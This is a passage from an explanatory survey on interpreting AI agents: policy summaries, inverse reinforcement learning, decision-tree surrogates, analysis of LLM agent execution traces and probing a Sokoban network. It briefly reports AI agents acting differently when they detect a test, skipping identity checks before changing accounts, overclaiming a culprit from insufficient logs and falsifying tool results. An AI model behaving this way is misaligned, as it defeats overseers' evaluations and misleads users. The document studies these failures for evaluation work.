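The hospital robot shows how a summary can mislead people about when an agent takes each action. Suppose that with a low battery the robot values the long corridor at 8 and the short one, where it might run flat, at −50. With a healthy battery it values the short corridor at 10 and the long one at 8. The gaps are 58 and 2, so all five clips will show the robot taking the long corridor with a low battery. A viewer could easily conclude that the robot prefers the long corridor, although it takes the short one 70% of the time. Amir and Amir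 recommend that summaries also convey how often each situation arises.

The score relies on the agent's own estimates, so a badly trained agent may give a low score to the situations it misjudges. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that clips with the largest value gaps tend to show an agent's best performance, and adds other criteria for choosing moments so that people can also see the agent's limitations. The score also depends on the worst available action. Pac-Man has at most four moves, but an agent with hundreds of possible actions will nearly always have a disastrous one that it would never consider, which makes almost every state look important.

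Two agents may also act alike in the important states and differ everywhere else, so their summaries will look much the same even if one is far better overall. *I Don't Think So* (2021) therefore proposes summaries made of moments when the two agents disagree. These help someone who has to choose between agents, but not someone who has only one agent and wants to know what it does.

### Inferring a goal

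Clips show what a robot does only in the situations they contain. An observer who knew the robot's goal could predict what it would do in a building it has never entered. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal as a reward function. The observer starts with a model of how the environment responds to each action, along with either recorded runs or the complete policy, and finds a reward function under which the observed behaviour is the best available. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem in this form. Ng and Russell remark that the reward is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy (quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

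But many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every action in every state fits any agent, because it makes all policies equally good. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences. Other differences lead to different predictions when the environment changes. One reward for the hospital robot might favour quick deliveries and heavily penalise a flat battery. Another might reward the robot for being in the long corridor whenever its battery is low. Both fit every trip in the log. If the hospital moves the charger to the short corridor, we should expect the robot to go there to recharge under the first reward but not under the second. Recording more trips with the charger in its old place wouldn't show which reward is correct.

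Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. They also favoured simple rewards, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes as zero in all but a few states. These preferences are reasonable conventions about what a goal looks like, but they aren't evidence about the agent. The ambiguity remains, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the problem as ill-posed.

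Making the inferred reward readable doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write a reward as a computer program and improve it by evolutionary search until it fits an expert's runs. People can check the program for mistakes, and agents trained on it performed well on several benchmarks, but a different program might have fitted the same runs.

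The observer's list of possible goals also limits which goal they can infer. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, describe an agent in a grid with three possible destinations. They call a path legible if it narrows down which destination the agent is heading for, ideally from the first step. They point out that the agent's real goal may not be on the observer's list. If it isn't, even a perfectly legible path can lead the observer to infer the wrong goal.

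### Telling goals from errors

So far the observer has assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. A common way to relax this assumption is to suppose that the agent chooses each course of action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that it makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely. This works for random mistakes, but if the agent repeats the same mistake, the observer will take it for a preference.

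Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of competence altogether. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who already knows the policy π perfectly still has to find a pair for which

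p(R) = π

Any reward can be part of such a pair, since the observer can define a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They then exhibit three very simple pairs that fit any policy:

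- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless. The agent has no goal.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent wants everything it does and never errs.
- The reward is −1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Everything the agent does is a mistake.

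Any pair that fits π can be used to compute it, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three pairs adds only a few lines of code to π, so all three are close to the minimum. A sensible account of an agent has to add more, because it must specify which actions are errors and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that specifying this for people takes a lot of information. For instance, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of both shifts. This part of their argument is a conjecture with qualitative support, and it is weaker for an artificial agent whose designers gave it a simple reward and a standard planning method.

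Another result applies to both people and machines. If a planner p and a reward R produce the behaviour, reversing both produces the same behaviour and makes the description barely longer. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that competently pursues a goal from one that pursues the opposite goal and fails at every step.

Moving the charger doesn't settle this kind of question. If the robot keeps going down the long corridor afterwards, it may want to recharge but be following an outdated rule, or it may want to be in the corridor and be succeeding. People will favour the first explanation because they know why hospitals buy robots. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, and could not have learned this from behaviour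 alone.

The same doubt arises with agents built on language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on moving through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door gone but the key still there, the agent picked up the key in 17% of 100 runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another layout, two routes were equally short but one had a useless key on it, and the agent picked up that key 67% of the time. The agent may have come to treat keys as worth having, or it may have misjudged whether it needed one, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

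Failures are just as hard to interpret. The agent moved less accurately in larger and more cluttered grids, but a wrong move there may reflect a harder problem rather than a weaker goal. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify a goal if the observer can design the environments and the agent sees everything, maximises its reward perfectly and keeps the same goal in new settings. They don't expect language-model agents to meet these conditions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent breaks another condition if it acts differently when it detects a test, because its behaviour then depends on how the observer collects the data. Agents can also learn a goal that only happened to coincide with the intended one during training.

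### Fitting a substitute policy

A surrogate model copies the agent's choices without assigning it a goal. To build one, a person must be able to put the agent in a state and see what it does, and usually needs a simulator. The surrogate is most often a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of tests on the state, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle. It can also be a rule list or an equation.

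The usual measure of a surrogate's behavioural faithfulness is its fidelity, the share of states on which it chooses the same action as the agent. For an agent with policy π and a surrogate with policy π̂,

F(d) = P(π̂(s) = π(s)), with s drawn from d

Here d is a distribution over states, and a fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing d. For the hospital robot, the surrogate "always take the short corridor" has a fidelity of 70% over all trips but 0% over trips that start with a low battery.

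A simple way to build a surrogate is to record the agent's runs and fit a tree to its choices. The tree then learns only about states the agent reached. If it once chooses differently when it runs on its own, it may end up somewhere the agent never went, make further errors there and drift further away. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid this with an algorithm called VIPER, which trains the tree on states that the tree itself visits:

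1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round this policy is the original network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Look up what the network would do in each of those states, and add the states and the network's actions to a growing dataset.
3. Draw a training set from the dataset, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the reward the network can expect from s onwards.
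4. Fit a new decision tree to the training set.
5. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that performs best in validation.

When the network takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals maxₐ Q(s, a), so the weight in the third step is the same number that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose its clips. VIPER uses it to decide in which states the tree's accuracy matters most.

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the benefit of this weighting with an example in which counting agreements with the best policy selects the worse of two surrogates. An agent moves along a row of squares, with a prize of 30 just below a square near the left end and a prize of 29.5 at the right end. The best policy walks left and then steps down. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the best policy on nine of its ten moves, but it walks past the square where it should step down and earns nothing. A surrogate that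 always goes right agrees on only one of its ten moves but earns 29.5.

In the video game Pong, the original network read the screen, while the tree received seven numbers that described the ball and the paddle. After 80 rounds, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21. DAGGER, an earlier algorithm that runs a similar loop without the weights, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. In cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, a tree of three nodes (one question and two answers) was enough for a perfect score. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the network, 4,014 against 4,189.

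A tree with three nodes is easy to understand, but one with 769 may not be. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection to VIPER. A computer can always list the conditions that led to any one action, but nobody could work through the whole larger tree in their head. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a program could check. They needed under three seconds per state to compute how far the Pong tree's inputs could shift before its action changed. A tool for neural networks took up to 11 minutes on a comparable network and ran out of time on one of the five states.

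The checks also found a difference between a tree and its network. In a simplified Pong with no opponent, a tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 trial games, as the network had. The checking program then found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth, and the tree can miss. The network didn't have this fault, so anyone using the tree to explain it would have wrongly warned that the network could miss in this way.

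### Agreement over a step, a run and many runs

Fidelity per step says little about whole runs. Suppose a surrogate makes the same choice as the agent in 95% of the states along the agent's own runs, and its errors are independent of one another. It will agree with the agent throughout a run of 50 steps with probability

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or 7.7% of the time. To agree throughout 90% of such runs, it would have to match the agent on about 99.8% of steps. Real errors tend to cluster. If all of them fell in a few strange runs, the surrogate could match most runs from start to finish with the same 95%. An evaluator therefore has to measure agreement over whole runs directly, and should also record where the first difference occurs.

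A surrogate can match an agent's totals over a thousand runs without matching its individual choices. If the hospital robot takes the long corridor on 30% of trips, a surrogate that picks that corridor at random 30% of the time reproduces the log's totals but agrees with the robot on only 58% of individual trips (0.3² + 0.7²). This surrogate is accurate enough for planning how often to clean each corridor, but it can't explain any single trip.

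### Building a readable agent or interpreting an opaque one

A surrogate can also play better than a faithful copy of the agent would. Bewley (2020) argues in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* that researchers who extract readable policies often mix two projects. The first is to build a readable agent that will do the job itself, with the original network as a teacher that people can discard once the new agent performs well. The second is to interpret an opaque agent that will stay in use. In that case the surrogate is a tool for studying the agent, and researchers don't need to measure how well it would do the job alone.

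Bewley adapts the argument from Zhou, who made it for classifiers in 2004. When the opaque model gets a case wrong, a surrogate can either copy the error, which improves fidelity, or correct it, which improves performance. If the hospital robot keeps going to the charger's old place, a surrogate that goes to the new one would perform better but explain the robot less well, because it would hide the fault that the staff most need to know about.

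With agents, a substitute model can achieve one of the two aims without the other even when no such correction is made, because small differences in choices lead to different states. Bewley cites trees that he and colleagues fitted to car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the original policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized ones were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In a Mario game, another group trained a tree for fidelity to a network, and it earned about 30% less reward than the network did. Increasing the tree's depth from six to seven roughly doubled its size but did not increase its reward. Neither set of scores measures how well the tree explains the original agent.

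Anyone who measures a surrogate's fidelity must also choose which states to measure it on. Bewley distinguishes fidelity on the states the agent visits, on the states the surrogate visits, and on states chosen because they are of special interest. The agent's own states are the natural default for interpretation, though a safety engineer may care more about rare states in which a wrong action would have severe consequences. VIPER gives such states more weight, which can suit an interpreter too, provided they report the weighting with the score.

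Bewley criticises VIPER for fitting a tree to the states the tree visits and then analysing the tree to prove things about the network, which may visit different states. This seems unfair to Bastani and colleagues, who present their proofs as proofs about the tree, which could run in the network's place. They were building a readable agent, so the tree's own states were the right ones to train on. The criticism does apply to anyone who uses the tree to explain the network. They would have to measure the tree's fidelity again on states from the network's own runs.

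## Explaining tool-using agents from their execution records

HIGHLIGHTS and VIPER both need the agent's action values and a simulator to rerun it in. A company that runs an agent built on a language model often has neither. It usually has an execution trace, which is a chronological log of the run's messages, tool calls, tool outputs and errors. When a customer complains that the agent cancelled the wrong flight, someone has to use this log to work out where the run went wrong.

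### Why feature scores don't locate an error

A popular method for explaining single predictions is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It divides a prediction among the input features, so that the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average one. For a model with n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

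S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S keep their actual values. In effect, the method adds feature i to each of these sets and averages the changes in output.

This works well for a model that turns one input into one output. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried it on classifiers that separate IT job adverts from others. The word "software" pushed predictions towards IT and "accounting" pushed them away. They then altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the features kept the same order of importance. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order, was 0.86 for a simple model that adds up weighted word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

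An agent's run is harder to score. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel her Boston flight and keep her Chicago one. At step 3 the agent looks up both bookings. At step 5 it writes a note that swaps the two reservation numbers, and at step 9 it cancels the Chicago flight. If we apply SHAP to the cancellation, the features are the pieces of text the agent has in front of it at step 9. The reservation number in the note should get a high score because the agent relied on it. But the score doesn't show that the number was wrong, or that the agent itself wrote it at step 5. The evidence of the mistake is the lookup from step 3, which may get a low score because the agent ignored it.

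SHAP is hard to apply to a whole run because it needs a fixed list of features that it can switch on and off. If the agent sees something different at step 3, it may call a different tool at step 4 and never produce the later text we wanted to score. Some errors are also omissions, such as failing to ask the customer to confirm the cancellation, and no feature represents the missing question.

Chaduvula and colleagues accept that scores for a single step can be informative, but the scores would need to come with the actions available to the agent, the information behind its choice, and a way to connect the steps into an account of the run.

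### Checking runs against six rules

Chaduvula and colleagues instead have a language model read each trace and mark it against six rules. The agent should act in line with the user's goal, follow a coherent plan, choose suitable tools, call them with valid inputs, keep an accurate picture of the situation from step to step, and notice and recover from errors. The judge, GPT-5, received the trace but not the outcome of the run. That information might have led it to find more faults in failed runs, which would link violations to failure even if the two were unrelated.

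One set of traces came from TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks to book, change or cancel flights. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, used tools to read and change a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state and, on some tasks, the agent's replies contain required text.

The clearest result concerned state tracking, the rule about keeping an accurate picture of the situation. The judge found violations in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with a violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without one succeeded 73.5% of the time. These percentages look less solid as counts. They come from 50 runs, with violations in 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes. The paper's rates for the other five rules fit the same totals:

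| Rule | Failed runs with a violation (of 19) | Successful runs with a violation (of 31) | Success rate with a violation | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 10 | 6 | 38% | 74% |
| Intent alignment | 12 | 13 | 52% | 72% |
| Plan adherence | 4 | 4 | 50% | 64% |
| Error recovery | 13 | 21 | 62% | 63% |
| Tool choice | 5 | 9 | 64% | 61% |
| Tool correctness | 6 | 14 | 70% | 57% |

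The paper's table of results, however, lists 22 failures and 28 successes. If the table is right, three of the 31 successes were really failures, and the link with state tracking could be stronger or weaker depending on which three. The link would be weakest if the judge had found no state-tracking violation in any of them, which would leave violations in 10 of 22 failures and 6 of 28 successes.

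Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as unlikely as the one observed. That probability is about 3% for 10 of 19 against 6 of 31, and about 13% for 10 of 22 against 6 of 28. Chaduvula and colleagues also tested six rules, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance. Even if we accept the first set of counts, the 36-point difference in success rates has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 64 points. The data therefore give some reason to think that runs with state-tracking violations fail more often, but the size of the difference remains very uncertain.

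They also can't show that the violations caused the failures. The paper's abstract states that state-tracking inconsistency "reduces success probability by 49%", which is the relative drop from 73.5% to 37.5%. But a customer with seven bookings gives the agent more to lose track of and more ways to fail for other reasons. To test for a cause, someone would have to correct the agent's information about the bookings halfway through a run and see whether it then succeeded more often. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the method mainly supports correlational conclusions.

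Success on this benchmark is a rough measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, because many of them require leaving the database unchanged. This could inflate the link between success and state tracking, since an agent that does very little has little to lose track of and still often passes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also reports errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks, which made frontier agents look much less reliable over repeated attempts than they were.

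The second set of traces, from a benchmark of web-based tasks, AssistantBench, contains even less information because only 2 of 33 runs succeeded. The judge found poor tool choices in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and Chaduvula and colleagues call such choices "hard blockers". But if the 15 runs with poor tool choices had been picked at random from the 33, there would be a 29% chance that neither success was among them.

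### Applying SHAP to the rule violations

Chaduvula and colleagues also tried SHAP on the airline runs, after reducing each run to six yes-or-no values, one per rule. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from these values and computed SHAP scores for its predictions. The average size of the scores was 0.473 for intent alignment, 0.422 for state tracking and 0.415 for tool correctness. For the other three rules, it was between 0.090 and 0.122.

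Intent alignment comes first here, although state tracking had the larger gap in success rates. Much of the reason is how often each violation occurs. For a linear model, SHAP's formula reduces to

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

which is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If a violation occurs in a share p of runs, the average size of its score is 2p(1 − p)|wᵢ|, which is largest when p is one half. The judge found intent violations in 25 of the 50 runs and state-tracking violations in 16. Assuming that the averages come from these same runs, the weights work out at about 0.95 for intent alignment and 0.97 for state tracking. A single violation of either rule therefore shifts the prediction by about the same amount, and intent alignment ranks higher because agents broke that rule more often.

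Tool correctness also ranks high, even though runs that broke this rule succeeded slightly more often than runs that didn't. This can happen because the ranking averages the size of the scores, ignoring their direction. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the rule picks up minor, recoverable errors, perhaps from agents that attempt more complicated tool use. The difference could also be due to chance, since the rule was broken in 6 of 19 failed runs and 14 of 31 successful ones.

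They conclude that SHAP can rank the rules overall but cannot diagnose a particular run. This is right, but the experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because the six values don't record individual steps and no method could use them to find the step where a run went wrong. The scores also explain a regression that was not given the agent's messages or tool calls. A better argument against SHAP is that its scores measure influence, and someone looking for an error needs to know which influence was mistaken.

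We don't yet know whether the judge does better on individual runs. Chaduvula and colleagues report that it consistently finds where a run breaks down, but they didn't compare its marks with human marks or with errors whose location they already knew.

### Rules from the agent's own instructions

The six rules are general, so the judge has to decide what counts as a coherent plan or a suitable tool. An agent's instructions often contain more precise rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract such rules from the agent's prompt and tool descriptions and then check traces against them. For example, the airline agent must not write to the customer in the same message as a tool call.

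In one run, a customer called Sophia had seven reservations and suspected that some were duplicates. The agent found the overlapping flights and, with her agreement, cancelled two of them. The database ended in the correct state, so the run got a perfect score. AgentPex nevertheless found four messages that combined text with a tool call. It also found that the agent broke a rule against subjective comments by telling Sophia that her itinerary "now makes more sense". The plan that AgentPex derived from the task required the agent to look up the reservations again to check that the cancellations had gone through, but the agent never did.

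Among 58 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Most of these violations did not harm the result, but they still help in understanding the agent because they show habits that are not visible in the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had similar success rates, but only o4-mini changed accounts without checking the customer's identity, which it did seven times. Claude combined text with tool calls 449 times, GPT-4.1 29 times, and o4-mini never.

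People checked 13 of the violations AgentPex reported and agreed with all of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and doesn't show how many violations the tool missed. The habits may also have changed with newer models. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 succeeded in 1,404 of 1,797 airline runs (78%) on the successor to TAU-bench, compared with roughly 40% for the three models Sharma and colleagues studied on a selection of airline, retail and telecom tasks.

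Reading traces can also show that a score is invalid. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built the system that recorded Chaduvula and colleagues' traces. Using automated log analysis, they found that a data leak had invalidated the results of a different TAU-bench agent, and they excluded that agent.

### Naming the step where a run went wrong

If most successful runs also break rules, finding a violation in a failed run doesn't show that it mattered. Someone repairing the agent wants to know which step was decisive, but people don't fully agree on what "decisive" means. Suppose one part of an agent invents a fact and a second part, which is supposed to check facts, misses it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) count the checker's step as decisive, because the run could still have recovered until then. A developer who wants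 fewer invented facts might reasonably choose the first part's step instead. Even with a shared definition, the experts who labelled the paper's traces agreed only moderately at first on the decisive step, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

The task is also difficult for language models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested twelve models on identifying the failing step from a log. The best accuracy was 52% on short traces, which averaged nine steps (GPT-5.6 Terra), and 39% on traces that averaged 29 steps (Claude Opus 4.8). The models were better at identifying which part of the system was responsible, with top scores of 67% on the short traces and 82% on the longer ones. But if that part acts ten times in a run, there are still ten steps to search for the failure.

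Methods can score much higher when researchers plant the errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to pick out the decisive step in a failed run by comparing the wording of the steps. It was right in 91% of runs with planted errors, but in only 27% of runs that had failed naturally. Planted errors may leave traces in the wording that natural ones don't, so the 91% is a poor guide to how well the method would work on real failures.

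Duan and colleagues' results also suggest a reason to find the faulty step before trying to explain it. When their system classified the error from the selected step alone, it correctly identified the responsible part, the step and the error type in 77% of cases with planted errors, compared with 69% when it classified the error from the whole trace. Later steps often repeat or react to an earlier mistake, which can make the original mistake look like a different type.

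### One requirement through a structured report

All these methods help developers find faults, but a user may just want to know how the agent reached its answer, whether or not it was right. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) presents a method for such users that converts a trace into a structured report and then into a short narrative. The report tracks each thing the agent had to establish and compares what the agent did with the evidence it had at the time.

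Suppose a user asks whether the architect of a town's library was born before 1900. The method first splits the question into requirements that it can check separately. One of them is to find the architect's year of birth. The agent's run has three steps:

1. It looks up the library. The page names the architect but gives no dates.
2. It looks up the architect. The page gives the year of birth as 1893.
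3. It answers yes.

For each step before the answer, the report records three yes-or-no facts about the requirement. The first is the agent's commitment, which depends on whether its next action treats the year of birth as settled. After step 1 the agent goes on to look up the architect, so it still treats the year as unknown. After step 2 it answers the question, so it treats the year as known. The second fact is internal evidence, meaning that the agent's own text, such as a written reflection or the input to a tool, supplies the year. The third is external evidence, meaning that a tool's output supplies it. A fixed rule then turns the three facts into a label:

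| Next action treats it as settled | Agent's own text supports it | Tool output supports it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Fully Grounded |
| yes | yes | no | Self Grounded |
| yes | no | yes | Externally Grounded |
| no | no | no | Genuine Gap |
| yes | no | no | Ungrounded |
| no | yes | no | Missed Internal Evidence |
| no | no | yes | Missed External Evidence |
| no | yes | yes | Missed Recognition |

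After step 1 the agent has no evidence of the year and doesn't act as though it had any, so the label is Genuine Gap. After step 2 the page supplies the year and the agent acts on it, so the label becomes Externally Grounded. If the agent had also noted "born 1893" in its own text, the label would be Fully Grounded.

Suppose the agent had answered yes straight after step 1. It would have treated the year as settled although nothing in the trace supplied it, so the label for that action would be Ungrounded. The answer could still be right, because the model may have remembered the year from its training. But the label means that the record contains no support for this part of the answer, which gives the user a good reason to check it.

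Suppose instead that the agent had found the page with the date and then searched for the architect's year of birth again. The label would be Missed External Evidence, because the agent acted as if the question were still open. The agent may have overlooked the date, or it may have wanted a second source, which would be sensible if the first page looked unreliable. The label is the same in both cases, so it's better to treat it as a reason to examine the step than as a finding that the agent was careless.

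The weakest label is Self Grounded, which Vineis and colleagues group with the labels for behaviour that matches the evidence. An agent that invents a date and answers at once is labelled Ungrounded, but it could be labelled Self Grounded if it first writes the invented date down, as in "the architect was born in 1893". The agent's own text is a self-report that may not reflect what led to the answer, so a user should treat this label with nearly as much caution as Ungrounded.

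A language model proposes the facts at each step and must point to the entry in the trace that supports each one. Ordinary code rejects proposals whose pointers are missing or lead to the wrong kind of entry, such as a tool output offered as internal evidence. The code then computes the labels. Another call to the language model, instructed to use only the report's contents, writes the narrative. Readers can follow a sentence in the narrative back through the report to the original log.

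### How faithful the reports were

Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 traces. Two agents they built each answered 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several pages. The other 116 traces came from TRAIL, a public collection of runs on the same GAIA questions. For comparison, they had the same language model fill in the whole report from a single prompt, using the same traces. They also had it write a narrative directly from each trace, without a report.

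To measure faithfulness to the log, they had people annotate 32 of the traces by hand, using the same format as the reports. The fidelity score is

fidelity = (annotated entries that the report reproduces) / (all annotated entries)

where an entry is one requirement at one step. The full method averaged 0.816 and the single prompt 0.061.

An entry counted as wrong if any part of it was wrong, including the commitment, the evidence, the pointer to the evidence or the label. This strict matching makes moderate differences in accuracy look much larger. If each entry had five independent parts, a method that got 96% of the parts right would score about 0.82, and one that got 57% right would score about 0.06. The single prompt did badly, but its score doesn't mean that 94% of what it wrote was false. The human annotators also used the full method's own scheme, so the score measures both how well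 a report follows that scheme and how well it describes the run. Even so, the full method did better on all 31 traces that had both reports, and the gap is too wide for strict matching alone to explain.

The full method produced a report and a narrative for all 548 traces. The direct prompt failed to produce a narrative for 99 of them (18%), even after as many as 20 attempts. This was partly because some traces were too long for the free Gemini plan that Vineis and colleagues used, so a larger limit might have prevented some of the failures.

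People also preferred the narratives based on reports. On the 26 traces where they could compare the full method's narrative with the direct one, they rated the full method's higher in overall quality 22 times and the same 4 times. They judged 46% of the direct narratives plainly unfaithful to the trace, though many of these read well and seemed complete.

A model judge was much more lenient than people. Of 23 direct narratives that both rated, people gave 22% a positive rating for overall quality, while the judge gave 83% a positive rating. (The paper's appendix puts the human figure for direct narratives at 31%.) The judge gave negative ratings to only three of the 18 that people rated negatively. Vineis and colleagues used this judge to compare narratives across the larger set of traces, where it also favoured the full method. Its leniency towards weak narratives probably understates the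 advantage people would find.

The judge did better on the narrower task of comparing each narrative with the full method's structured report. It rejected 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful to the trace. But it was too strict. Based on the published percentages, it also rejected about 20 of the 70 narratives that people had accepted. A judge given such a report could therefore help find unfaithful narratives, provided that a person reviews the ones it rejects.

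These are ratings of the narratives, and nobody tested whether readers could predict the agent's behaviour better after reading them.

### What the log leaves out

An explanation that is faithful to a log is also of little use if the log lacks what the reader needs. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of missing information on 220 failed runs. An AI system named the decisive step 30% of the time when it could read the complete traces, but only 17% of the time without the inputs to each step and the description of the system. Letting it re-run the agent from a suspect step raised the figure only from 30% to 33%, so in this test a fuller log helped more than re-running the agent.

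Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, examined which parts of a log models need to trace a failure to the step that caused it. They built simulated workflows in which one component chooses a valid reference to the wrong record, such as the wrong order. The error becomes visible only when a later step uses the reference to update that record. Given complete logs, five models named the step where the error began in between 34% and 97% of faulty runs. Zhu and Pu then cut the logs down to the fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. The models still detected nearly every failure, but they named the right step at most 0.5% of the time. Almost all their answers pointed to the later update.

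Removing only the content of the decisions (which reference each component had chosen) reduced the accuracy of all five models to zero. Zhu and Pu built the runs in pairs with the same visible failure but a different faulty component. Without the decisions, the two logs in a pair were identical, so no reader could have told them apart. In the terms used earlier for the hospital robot, the record merged two histories that must be kept separate to answer the question.

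In such a case, an honest answer is that the log doesn't contain enough evidence to identify the culprit, and the models had instructions to say so. When logs were detailed but ambiguous, Claude Opus 5 still named a single culprit in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. A fluent explanation of a failure therefore doesn't show that the log contained enough evidence to support it.

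Structured reports are less prone to this because they require a pointer for every claim, but gaps in the log still affect their labels. If the agent looks up the architect and the log omits the page it retrieved, a report will label the answer Ungrounded even though the agent had good evidence. The TRAIL traces, which mostly record the agent's reasoning and show no explicit calls to external tools, had the lowest fidelity of the three agents' traces (0.64, compared with 0.84 and 0.90), although only eight of them had human annotations. A report could also make the opposite error. If it reproduced a falsified tool result, like those METR found, it would match the log but misdescribe the run. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can explain only the behaviour and evidence that the trace records.

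## Interpreting the mechanism inside an agent

An execution trace records what an agent read, wrote and did, but not the computation that produced each action. Engineers who run the agent's network themselves can record that computation too by saving its activations, but these are just numbers, with no labels to explain what they represent.

Researchers usually proceed in four steps. They record activations while the agent acts, propose something the activations might represent, and train a probe to find it. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a fact, such as whether the agent's battery is low. Finally, the researchers intervene by changing the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changes as their proposal implies.

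The hospital robot shows why the last step is necessary. From the corridor log alone, an observer couldn't tell whether the robot responds to its battery level or counts its short trips. Suppose engineers record its activations at the start of each trip and train a probe on them that predicts a low battery almost perfectly. In an ordinary week the battery runs low after two or three short trips, so the probe may be detecting the trip count instead. The engineers could distinguish the two by testing the probe on recordings from a weekend when the robot stood idle and its battery drained. But even if the probe does detect the battery level, this shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it. If the engineers write the "low battery" pattern into the activations of a fully charged robot and it turns into the long corridor, they have evidence that its choice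 depends on that pattern.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good play seems to require looking ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays well without a built-in planner. They trained it for 250 million steps by model-free reinforcement learning, which gives the agent no model that predicts what its moves will do.

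The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board from one step to the next. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Bush and colleagues call each pass a tick.

Networks of this design outperform some agents that do have an explicit model, and they solve more puzzles if they get extra time before the first move. This behaviour suggests planning, but a large stock of learned rules of thumb might also produce it. Bush and colleagues therefore define an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the evaluation influence what it does.

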